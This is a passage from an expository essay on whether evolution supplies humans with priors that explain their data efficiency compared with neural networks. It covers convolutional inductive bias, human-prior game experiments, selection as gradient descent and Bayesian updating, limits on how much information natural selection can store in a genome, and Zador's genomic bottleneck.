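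One of their tasks uses a row of *d* pixels, all black except for two white ones. The network has to tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network that starts from random weights and trains with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, needs at least *d*/10 examples to reduce its expected error to 0.25. A convolutional network that fits all of its examples needs at most seven to reach zero error with 95 per cent probability, however long the row is. For a row of a million pixels, the fully connected network needs at least 100,000 examples.

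A fully connected network's design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. The network would learn just as well if the pixels of every picture were shuffled in the same way. It therefore has to learn about each part of the picture separately, while a convolutional network applies what it learns in one part to all the others.

With plain gradient descent, the disadvantage can grow even faster. In one task, the network receives a list of random numbers and must determine whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the list's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the examples needed. The number a convolutional network needs doesn't depend on the length.

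A wide enough fully connected network could do everything the convolutional network does, by setting unneeded weights to zero and making others equal, but ordinary training needs a great many examples to find that solution. The convolutional network needs fewer examples because its design and training method together favour such solutions.

The instruction to reuse a filter everywhere takes only a few lines of code, yet it replaces about 100,000 examples in the task with the white pixels. In the same way, even a small genome could save a learner a lot of data. But the evidence for such a large saving is narrow, because Li and colleagues constructed the tasks to bring out the difference. The convolutional networks also did better on real photographs, but the task, judging whether one colour channel was stronger than another, was still artificial. The theorem does not give the factor by which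 a prior would reduce the data needed to recognise cats or learn a language.

### Taking away people's priors

An experimenter can make an adult's knowledge useless, even though nobody can reset the adult's synapses to random values. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a simple game in which a figure must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters. They didn't tell players the goal. They changed the game's appearance or controls but kept its underlying structure and shortest route the same, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

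| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects look misleading, such as ice cream instead of spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and every platform looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
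| Plain blocks hide among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| No visual cues to objects at all | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the version without these cues, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Players also gave up so often that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the average covers only those who finished, it understates how hard this version was.

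To check whether the new graphics were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a program on similar changes to a smaller game, since the full one was too difficult for it. The program learned by trial and error, with an added reward for curiosity. Disguising the objects or the platforms made no significant difference to how long it took. It took nearly twice as long only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this slowdown to the program's convolutional network.

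People still had a large advantage over the program after losing some of their cues. In the smaller game, they needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The program needed about 4 million with either, which is about 600 times what people needed with the unfamiliar graphics. Players also kept some of their priors, since they still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

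Knoche cites the experiment as evidence that sample efficiency depends largely on the representations a learner starts with. In the discussion of the essay, a reader describes the reverse case, in which researchers wrote assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program. The program then learned Atari-style games from almost as little play as people need. Another reader objects that the program did not use deep learning, so it can't show how efficient a neural network would be with the same assumptions. The result does suggest that a good prior can make up for much of the difference between programs and people in games of this kind.

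Neither result shows where people get their priors. The players were adults, and their times would have been the same whether evolution had supplied all of their priors or none. Some of the knowledge they could no longer use was clearly learned, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. Some may be inherited. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies have a basic notion of objects by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The cues that mattered most in the game were roughly those that children can use earliest. But a two-month-old has already had two months of experience, and an early ability may matter most because later learning builds on it.

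It also shows that priors can hurt. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Counting priors and experience separately

Chollet's definition of intelligence distinguishes skill that comes from priors from skill that comes from experience. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how much the new situations differ from those it trained on. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors needed to acquire them. If two systems start with similar knowledge and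 get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

He counts both because developers can use either to reach any level of skill. They can write a chess program full of expert rules, or train one on millions of games, and either program may play well without being good at learning anything else. Measuring only practice would therefore make the program with the expert rules look like an excellent learner. The argument from evolution is that comparing people with networks on practice alone favours people in the same way.

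In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. The definition is also hard to apply. He measures priors and experience by the lengths of the shortest programs that would produce certain results, and no general method can calculate those lengths, so nobody can use the definition to work out the score of a child or a language model.

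The separation is useful even without a score, because Chollet doesn't treat everything inborn as an unfair advantage. He argues that a fair test has to account for inborn knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects don't suddenly vanish. Inborn learning strategies don't need the same allowance, because they are part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. On this view, comparing people with an untrained network is unfair only to the extent that selection gave people knowledge rather than a better way of learning. Chollet admits that the boundary is not sharp. For example, the brain's inborn machinery for navigation could count as knowledge of space or as a specialised way of learning about it.

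## Is natural selection a form of learning like gradient descent?

Baxter's outer loop is an ordinary learning algorithm with access to the examples from every task, but natural selection has no such access. If natural selection still amounts to learning from the ancestors' experience, that experience should be counted in a comparison with a network's dataset.

The AI researcher Jacob Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that natural selection resembles gradient descent. He says that evolution compresses ancestral experience into DNA much as pretraining compresses text into parameters, and that the machine equivalent of human learning is in-context learning. He also claims that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists have found several mathematical links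 of this kind. All of them depend on simplifications, some of which leave out what matters most for efficiency.

### Climbing the fitness gradient

The gradient of fitness measures how much a population's average fitness would rise if each trait increased slightly. Gradient descent lowers an error while selection raises fitness, but that is only a difference of sign. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande derived the standard equation in 1979:

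Δ*z* = *G* × *s*

- Δ*z* is the change in the population's average traits over one generation.
- *s* is the gradient. For each trait, it gives the rise in the logarithm of average fitness per unit of increase, with the other traits held fixed.
- *G* is a matrix of genetic variances and covariances. The variances measure how much inherited variation each trait has. A covariance is positive if genes that increase one trait tend to increase the other.

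Suppose that deep beaks help finches crack seeds, while long beaks break more easily. The gradient is 0.2 per millimetre for depth and −0.1 for length. Both traits have a genetic variance of 1 mm², and their covariance is 0.8 mm², because many genes make the whole beak bigger. The changes in one generation are:

- depth: 1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.12 mm
- length: 0.8 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.06 mm

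Beaks become longer, although shorter ones would be better, because genes that increase depth also increase length. A plain gradient step would have added 0.2 mm of depth and removed 0.1 mm of length. Selection still raises the logarithm of average fitness, but only by about 0.018, compared with 0.05 for the plain step. Buckman's claim is therefore too strong as he states it, because a single trait can move against its own gradient even when the traits' combined change raises average fitness.

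This is not a deep difference from training, because Adam, the form of gradient descent mentioned earlier, also rescales the gradient before each step. But engineers choose Adam's rescaling to speed up training, while *G* depends on the variation a population happens to have. If every finch carried the same genes for beak depth, the average depth would not change no matter how steep the gradient was.

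The usual derivation also assumes that inherited trait values follow a bell curve and that a bird's fitness doesn't depend on how common its traits are. Predicting many generations ahead requires *G* to stay roughly constant. Even then, the equation gives only the expected change, which chance can easily outweigh in a small population.

### Random mutation can imitate gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a closer link for artificial networks. Their procedure takes a single network and repeats three steps:

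1. Add a small random number to every parameter. These numbers have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
2. Calculate how much the network's error changes.
3. Keep the new parameters if the error has not risen. If it has risen by Δ*U*, keep them with probability e<sup>−βΔ*U*</sup>, and otherwise restore the old ones.

The number β sets how strict the selection is. With β at 1,000, a mutation that raises the error by 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

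When the mutations are very small, the parameters change on average exactly as they would under gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the average change still follows the gradient, but a steeper slope no longer produces larger steps. The procedure never calculates a gradient. Mutations that happen to point downhill survive more often, so the average surviving mutation points downhill too.

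The researchers checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 parameters, they averaged 1,000 runs of mutation and selection, and for one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, they averaged 100. In both cases, the averaged parameters closely matched those from gradient descent. Single runs varied around the average, and in a test with less strict selection they differed greatly from it. With larger mutations, the averages no longer matched gradient descent, and very large mutations would prevent learning.

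Mutation steps follow the gradient on average, but each one is mostly random. In the strict version, a step moves the network by about 0.4σ in the direction of the gradient, while the total distance it moves is typically σ√(*N*/2), where *N* is the number of parameters. With 7,489 parameters, that is 61σ, so less than 1 per cent of the movement is useful. With 100 billion parameters, it would be about one part in 560,000. The procedure still works, because over many steps the random part tends to cancel out and the useful part adds up. But gradient descent finds the right direction for every parameter at once, using a few times the computation needed to calculate the error. Buckman, too, calls gradient descent vastly more efficient than natural selection.

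The procedure is also much simpler than biological evolution. It has no population, sex or genome, and each mutation directly changes the network's weights. Whitelam and colleagues note that more elaborate schemes, in which networks exchange information or mutations change the wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. They prove that blind variation and selection can follow a gradient, but not that natural selection follows one through the weights of a brain.

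### Selection as Bayesian updating

A different likeness concerns whole populations. Suppose that 10 per cent of the birds on an island have deep beaks and leave three offspring each, while the other 90 per cent leave one, and that offspring always resemble their parents. The average number of offspring is 1.2, so the share of deep-beaked birds in the next generation is 0.1 × 3/1.2, or 25 per cent. After two more generations it is 75 per cent. Biologists call the general formula the replicator equation:

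new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, has the same form:

new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. If 10 per cent of patients have a disease, and a symptom is three times as common with the disease as without it, a patient with the symptom has a 25 per cent chance of having the disease. Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), independently noticed the match between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation. Harper also connects the replicator equation to gradients. In its continuous form, the equation follows the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes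 the distribution of types. By that measure, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is a bigger step than a rise from 50 to 51 per cent.

The match is exact, but Shalizi's conclusion that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation doesn't imply that everything that follows the equation is learning. Two savings accounts with different interest rates also follow it, because the share of the total held in the account with the higher rate grows in the same way. Iacovacci (2026) makes this objection in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, along with two others. The match covers only pure selection in an infinite population, without mutation, and it ignores the random and neutral changes that make up most molecular evolution.

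The equation leaves out mutation, which is a serious limitation because selection by itself only chooses among types that already exist. A type that no bird belongs to has a share of zero, and the equation keeps it at zero, just as Bayes' rule never revives a hypothesis with no initial probability. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) finds that the equation with mutation corresponds to a different Bayesian calculation, in which the learner updates and then allows that the truth may have changed since the last observation. A weaker formal likeness therefore remains, but mutations are copying errors, and nothing makes their rate or direction match how the environment actually changes.

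Iacovacci prefers to treat each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control. If the mutant offspring does at least as well as the parent would have done at the same time, selection tends to retain the mutation. He develops this idea only for asexual organisms with one set of genes in a static environment, so it is no closer to human evolution than the Bayesian version.

On either view, a population "learns" which types reproduce, whereas a Bayesian learner favours hypotheses that predict the evidence. An animal that flees from every rustle in the grass is usually wrong about the danger, but it may leave more offspring than one that judges each rustle correctly and is occasionally slow to run.

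### What selection cannot learn

None of these results shows how complicated a mechanism selection can produce in a reasonable time. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats this as a problem in learning theory. He considers a mechanism that has to respond to many conditions, such as a cell that makes a protein depending on which of *n* other proteins are present. Each combination has an ideal response, and a mechanism's performance is the share of cases it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. A mechanism that is right 80 per cent of the time has a performance of 0.6.

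Mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection picks among them according to their total performance over a sample of experiences. The experiences influence the outcome only through this total. A class of ideal responses counts as evolvable if this process gets close to any member of the class from any starting point, while the numbers of variants, experiences and generations grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*².

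Valiant proved that the class of rules such as "respond if proteins 1 and 4 are both present" is evolvable, provided that every combination of proteins is equally common. The class of parities, which are rules such as "respond if an odd number of proteins 1 and 4 are present", is not evolvable. The table shows how well several imperfect mechanisms perform for each kind of rule.

| Proteins the mechanism uses | Both rules require all to be present | Both rules require an odd number |
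|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 (correct) | 1 | 1 |

In the first column of scores, each correct protein raises the score, so selection can improve the mechanism step by step. In the second, a mechanism with half of the right proteins does no better than one with none. With 30 proteins there are about a billion possible sets, and selection would have to find the right one by luck. But a learner that can examine single cases gets an equation from each one about which proteins belong to the set, and 40 random cases are enough to solve for the answer with more than 99.9 per cent probability.

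Selection therefore can't learn some things that a learning algorithm can. It is harder to say whether selection can learn everything that gradient descent can. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that an algorithm can learn from correlational statistical queries, a result that *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains. In each query, the algorithm chooses a function of the inputs and receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of how strongly it correlates with the right answer over all cases. The algorithm never receives individual examples.

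Gradient descent often works under the same restriction. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) points out that when training minimises the average squared error, the part of the gradient that depends on the right answers can be computed from correlations of this kind. Other error measures require a wider range of statistical queries, according to *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024), but parities are hard to learn with those too. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with rounded gradients does badly on average on such families unless the rounding is extremely fine. A computer rounds a small enough gradient to zero, and training then gets stuck. So the difficulty of learning parities doesn't distinguish selection from this idealised kind of training.

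Real training can avoid the restriction by reusing examples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) analyses a network that takes a second step on data it has already used. Because the first step changed the network in a way that depends on those examples, the second gradient contains more than a simple correlation with the answers. Selection can't reuse data this way, because it can't run the same lives again with slightly different genomes.

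Two processes can also belong to the same class and differ enormously in speed, because the definition counts both *n*² and *n*<sup>10</sup> steps as feasible. The definition also lets mutation be any efficient randomised algorithm, which is far more freedom than copying errors in DNA provide. Feldman's theorem therefore shows what selection could learn under favourable conditions, but not how fast human ancestors learned.

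### Evolution, brains and networks as blind fitting

The neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) extend the comparison to the brain in *Direct-fit to nature*. They argue that evolution, brains and artificial networks all work by "direct fit", adjusting a very large number of parameters until the behaviour suits the environment, without working out the rules behind it. Evolution produced wings without a theory of flight, and on their view the brain learns to recognise faces without a list of the features that distinguish them.

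Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network of about 180,600 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. The network interpolated between those points as accurately as the formula for the curve, but failed outside that range. They then replaced the curve outside the original range with an arbitrary wiggly line and trained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15. It fitted the whole range, which the sine formula could not have done. They conclude that in a complicated world, interpolation from dense and varied examples can work better than a simple rule. They compare the network's failure outside its range to that of an organism that dies when moved out of its habitat.

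If evolution is also blind fitting, that weakens the common contrast between a human mind that evolved to understand the world and a machine merely fitted to data. But the argument from evolution requires inheritance to reduce the data a person needs, and direct fit makes that data look more necessary. Hasson and colleagues say direct fit requires, among other conditions, that the learner sample the world densely and widely. GPT-2, their example of a language model, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. At six bytes a word, that is nearly 7 billion words, more than 30 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

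Hasson and colleagues answer that human input is richer than psychologists have assumed. People see thousands of examples of many everyday categories each year, from thousands of angles, and children hear several million words a year. But the data gap is based on word counts like these, so they can't close it. Hasson and colleagues also say that the genome may impose very strong priors, but that building in grammar or knowledge of objects would be inefficient if a child can extract them from experience. They accept that no brain is a blank slate, since evolution tuned its senses, its circuits and the balance between fixed wiring and learning. They don't say how much data this saves.

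Hasson and colleagues acknowledge that direct fit doesn't explain how people can learn a rule and apply it in situations unlike any they have met, or discover laws of nature from a limited number of observations. In comments for TechTalks' *Artificial neural networks are more similar to the brain*, Hasson and Nastase gave calculus as their best example and agreed that people did this better than the networks of the time. Language models have since become good at calculus, but only after training on far more mathematics than any student reads, so the example still counts against direct fit as an explanation of human efficiency. When critics pointed to rare situations, the researchers replied that people also fail in them, for instance when they first drive in snow. That is true, but a driver usually improves within a few hours, and the speed of this improvement still needs explaining.

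The term "interpolation" also becomes vague outside simple examples such as points on a line. A colour photograph of 220 by 220 pixels consists of 145,200 numbers, and a new one will almost never literally lie between earlier photographs. Hasson and colleagues mean that it lies between them in the features that matter for the task, such as the shape of a face. But a network has to learn those features, and how quickly it can do so depends on its inductive bias. Calling the result interpolation doesn't explain why one learner finds the right features after a thousand faces and another only after a million.

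### What selection does with a lifetime of experience

The formal results mostly treat what varies and what behaves as the same thing, but in animals they are separate. A mutation changes a gene, which affects synapses only through brain development. A mutation can make every neuron of one type more sensitive to dopamine, but it cannot single out the one synapse that made a monkey mistake a stick for a snake. Gradient descent makes such targeted corrections to individual weights all the time. Buckman acknowledges part of this problem. Like Patel, he notes that language models are larger than human DNA, and he adds that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn.

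Indirect control can also be an advantage. A single mutation that improves how all synapses change with experience helps with everything the animal learns, much as a convolutional network benefits from using the same filter across a whole picture. Selection may be reasonably well suited to improving a learning rule, though it is badly suited to storing facts.

Feedback from selection also covers a whole life at once. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* describes it as "aggregate over life experiences". An antelope might escape from lions twenty times, find water in a drought and then die young of an infection. Only the number of her surviving offspring affects the next generation's genes, and nobody could work out from that number which of her decisions were good. In pretraining, 40 trillion tokens provide 40 trillion correct answers to compare with the model's predictions,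 and the gradient measures how much each parameter contributed to every error. A human life provides one count of descendants, which also depends heavily on luck, so selection can add only a little information to the genome in each generation.

Selection also has no fixed dataset to return to. It may favour deep beaks during a drought and shallow ones during a wet decade. Predators, parasites and rivals evolve too, so a trait can lose its value because it has become common. Harper notes that fitness in the replicator equation can depend on the whole population, which has no counterpart in ordinary Bayesian updating. Learning is still possible under changing conditions. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends Feldman's proof to ideal responses that change gradually, and shows that exactly the same classes remain evolvable. Shalizi's theorems likewise allow conditions to fluctuate,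 as long as each type has a definite long-run fitness.

A changing environment affects which adaptations can accumulate. Selection for a particular beak depth may reverse within a few generations, while the advantage of treating objects as solid and lasting has held for every animal that had to catch, climb or avoid them. Over millions of years, evolution therefore mostly accumulates adaptations to what many different lives had in common. This is useful for a prior because it resembles the shared features in Baxter's model. Valiant similarly suggests that evolution consists of many stages, each made possible by the environment and by what earlier stages produced.

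Natural selection doesn't pass on what individuals learn, and this is the difference from gradient descent that matters most for counting data. When a developer trains a model further, training continues from the parameters that earlier data produced, but a child doesn't start from its parents' synapses. A woman who spent forty years learning where the fig trees in her valley grow may have raised more children as a result. Her children may inherit any genes that contributed to her good memory for places, but they don't inherit the locations. If she tells them where the trees are, that information counts as part of the children's own lifetime data.

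Buckman is therefore right that selection moves genomes in a direction that improves them, as training does with parameters. His claim that evolution compresses ancestral experience into DNA is much weaker, because that experience affects the DNA only by influencing who had descendants. Selection is better understood as an outer loop that favours animals able to learn from their own lives. Baxter's quantity *W* counts examples that the outer loop can examine one by one, but selection could never examine an ancestor's experiences that way. Adding the waking hours of every human ancestor to a child's data would therefore count an enormous amount of learning that was lost when the ancestors died.

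## How much can selection store in a genome?

Natural selection adds information to a genome when some animals leave more descendants than others because of their genes. Estimates of how many bits it can add per generation differ by a factor of about 100,000, but even the highest is tiny compared with what a brain or a neural network takes in. The genome also has limited room, and many people conclude from this that evolution can't be the counterpart of pretraining.

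### Bits per generation

In these calculations, the information in a stretch of DNA depends on how unlikely the stretch would be without selection. DNA has four letters. If chance alone would make all four equally likely at some position, and selection makes the letter there always A, selection has stored two bits.

The simplest argument for a low limit is based on the fraction of offspring that reproduce. In an example from *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children, and only two of them reproduce. Selecting one child in eight provides at most three bits of information. Most mammals have fewer young, and the article gives them a limit of one bit per generation, although an addendum reports simulations that cast doubt on the bound.

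The geneticist Motoo Kimura had reached a similar result by a different method in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). When a better version of a gene replaces an old one, animals that still carry the old version leave fewer descendants. Kimura showed that the information gained is proportional to this loss of fitness. From his estimate of the loss, he calculated a gain of 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. That is 12.5 megabytes, close to Baum's guess of 10 megabytes for the program in human DNA, though both figures are very rough.

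The physicist David MacKay modelled the effect of sex in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, each individual has a genome of *G* bits, and its fitness is the number of bits in the better of two states. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

Without sex, each child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations. The descendants of the fittest individual soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. Once many bits in the genome are right, most new mutations are harmful. Such a population gains about one bit per generation at best.

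In sexual reproduction, a child takes each bit at random from one parent or the other. Suppose the genome has 10,000 bits and half of them are right at the start. The number of right bits then has a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population averages about 40 more right bits than the population as a whole. Their children keep that higher average, and mixing the parents' bits produces enough variation for selection to repeat the process. In a large population, MacKay's equations imply that every bit will be right after about 2.5 × √*G* generations, where *G* is the number of bits in the genome. For 10,000 bits that is 250 generations, an average of 40 bits per generation.

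The advantage of sex grows with the size of the genome. Selection would take about 200,000 generations to store as many bits as the human genome holds, at an average of 31,000 bits per generation. But the model's assumptions are very generous, since every bit contributes to fitness independently and nobody dies through bad luck.

Sex alone doesn't explain why the estimates differ. In 1995, Robert Worden derived a limit that was typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, and Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, points out that his derivation already allowed for sexual reproduction. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, trace the low limits to something else. Kimura and Worden left out chance, and their limits hold only when selection is very strong. The general limit is:

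information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

- *N* is the size of the population.
- *k* is the number of parents that selection picks for each child, which is 2 if it acts on both parents.
- *C* is the cost of selection in bits. It measures how unequal the individuals' chances of becoming parents are. If all have the same chance, *C* is 0, and if the fitter half has all the children, *C* is 1.

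The early limits capped the gain at *C*, so the general limit is about *N* times higher. Suppose 100 animals each have one copy of a gene, and one animal has a new and better version. By luck alone, that version has a 1 per cent chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. If only its carrier reproduced, it would be certain to spread in a single generation. Raising the chance from 1 per cent to 100 per cent is a gain of 6.6 bits, and the cost is also 6.6 bits. A slight advantage produces a much smaller gain, but the cost falls by a larger factor. Under very weak selection, a population of 100 can gain up to 100 bits for every bit of cost.

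Weak selection can therefore store a little information in each of many genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals whose genomes had 1,000 positions, each with a slightly better and a slightly worse variant. Mutation kept undoing some of the effect of selection, and the two reached a balance in which roughly two thirds of the positions had the better variant, compared with half by chance. Together the positions held 88 bits, or about 0.09 bits each.

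For a human-like population with an effective size of 10,000 and a selection cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier adaptations.

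| Calculation | Bits per generation | Total after a million generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate | 0.29 | 36 kilobytes |
| MacKay's model without sex | at most about 1 | 125 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' human example | at most 600 | 75 megabytes |
| MacKay's model with sex | about 31,000 | the whole genome, after about 200,000 generations |

### What is left of the ancestors' experience

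At four bits per token, 600 bits is about 150 tokens of text. Each generation of ancestors took in vastly more. If 10,000 people each use their eyes for 30 years, and the eyes send the brain 12 million bits a second, the total is about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> bits. The next generation's genome gains at most one bit for every 10<sup>17</sup> bits those eyes sent to the brain.

Almost everything that the ancestors learned therefore died with them, and nobody can count it as a child's training data.

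The neuroscientist Anthony Zador writes in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that natural evolution succeeds only because it can draw on the life experiences of "quadrillions of individuals". He is partly right, because a large number of lives makes it more likely that what the genome stores is useful. Suppose a mutation raises a child's chance of surviving from 90 to 90.1 per cent. The difference is too small to notice in any one family, but over many generations in a population of 10,000 it gives the mutation a much better chance of spreading. However, a large number of lives doesn't increase how much the genome can store, and it doesn't give a child what those individuals learned.

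Estimates of evolution's computation can give the same false impression. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons, the researcher Ajeya Cotra multiplied the number of animals with nervous systems by the operations each performs per second and by the time such animals have existed. The result was about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, or 10<sup>17</sup> times her estimate of about 10<sup>24</sup> for a single human brain over roughly its first three decades. That computation left at most about six billion bits in the human genome, so evolution used more than 10<sup>31</sup> operations per bit.

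The effort a search takes doesn't determine the size of its result. Someone who tries every combination of a ten-digit lock may need ten billion attempts, but the result is only ten digits. Cotra's figure is relevant to how much computation AI developers might need if they had to repeat evolution's search, but it can't be converted into an amount of data that each child inherits.

### How much room the genome has

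The human genome has 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can store two bits, so it has room for 6.2 billion bits, or 0.78 gigabytes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives a figure of 3 gigabytes, which counts each base as a full byte. The correct figure is about a quarter of that, which helps his argument. Everyone inherits two copies of the genome, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

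Most of this space probably does very little. Hledík and colleagues report that less than 15 per cent of the human genome is under detectable selection, and Chris Rands and colleagues put the share at 8.2 per cent in 2014. The lower figure is about 250 million base pairs, which could hold up to 64 megabytes. Even this part holds less than its full capacity, because different sequences can do the same job. Several three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same building block of a protein, for example. The rest of the genome could still hold a good deal of information in total if very weak selection has slightly favoured some letters over others at millions of positions.

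Only a share of this can go to the brain, since the same genome also has to specify the liver, the skeleton and the immune system. Even if every base pair specified connections in the brain, there would be far too few base pairs to specify each connection separately. A brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which leaves one bit for every 16,000 synapses, or one for every 200,000 if only the 8.2 per cent counts.

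Zador calculates how many bits it would take to list every connection in the brain. Identifying one of the brain's about 100 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list would still leave out the strength of each connection.

A very small animal's genome could hold a list of all the connections between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes a little over eight bits, so the whole list would need about 7 kilobytes, while the worm's genome has room for 25 megabytes. Within an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from one worm to another.

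### Zador's argument for inborn behaviour

Zador calls this shortage of space the genomic bottleneck, but he still argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches, and he doubts that any learning algorithm could work so fast.

He also gives an evolutionary reason. If the adults of two species are equally capable, a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth would outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. More of its young would survive the month, and it could breed sooner. Learning is an advantage only when it leads to better adult performance, for instance because the surroundings change too quickly for genes to keep up. Selection should therefore make abilities inborn when they depend on things that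 stay the same from one lifetime to the next, and leave the rest to learning.

The genome contains rules for growing connections, so it doesn't need to list them. A single rule, that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, is enough to wire a billion neurons into a grid. Real brains are much less regular, but their wiring does have repeated patterns. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. Zador points out that the areas for sight and hearing have quite similar wiring. If a genome describes one circuit and the conditions for copying it, the description takes up the same space whether the brain contains a thousand copies or a million.

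The 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits are therefore the information needed to reproduce one particular brain, synapse by synapse, and no animal inherits such a detailed specification. Two mice can both run from a hawk although their synapses differ in billions of details, so the genome only has to ensure that the brain develops one of the huge number of wirings that produce the response.

Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be an advantage. A genome with unlimited room could store adaptations to every quirk of the ancestors' environment, including many that would be useless or harmful to their descendants. A small genome is more likely to keep general rules. In the terms of Geman and colleagues, the limit trades more bias for less variance. Zador cites a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours as evidence that human DNA could have been longer.

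The lungfish is weak evidence, since repeated sequences can make a genome very long without adding much useful information. Human DNA also seems to have unused capacity, given how little of it is under detectable selection. The rate at which mutations damage stored information might be a tighter limit than genome length. Older calculations put the number of positions that selection can protect at about one divided by the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection in a sexual population could in theory maintain far more, but they say that how much a real genome can hold is still an open problem.

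The claim about "most animal behaviour" also applies less to people than to other animals. Much of Zador's case rests on insects, spiders and young animals that must fend for themselves almost at once. He acknowledges that humans are outliers and may spend more time learning than any other species. For language, he proposes that genes provide a scaffold in certain brain areas and that experience supplies the grammar and vocabulary of a particular language. This proposal is compatible with a large or small inherited advantage, depending on how much the scaffold contributes.

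### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. The small network receives the labels of two neurons in the larger one and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the whole larger network. The researchers trained the small network so that the larger one would be good at its task before it had any training of its own.

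The saving can be very large. Suppose a layer in the larger network connects 784 pixels to 800 neurons, which takes 627,200 weights. Ten binary digits are enough to give each pixel a different label, and likewise each neuron. A small network with 20 inputs for the two labels, 30 hidden units and one output has only 661 parameters, about a 950th as many. It can't produce every set of 627,200 weights, but it can produce many regular ones, such as patterns where neighbouring pixels have similar connections.

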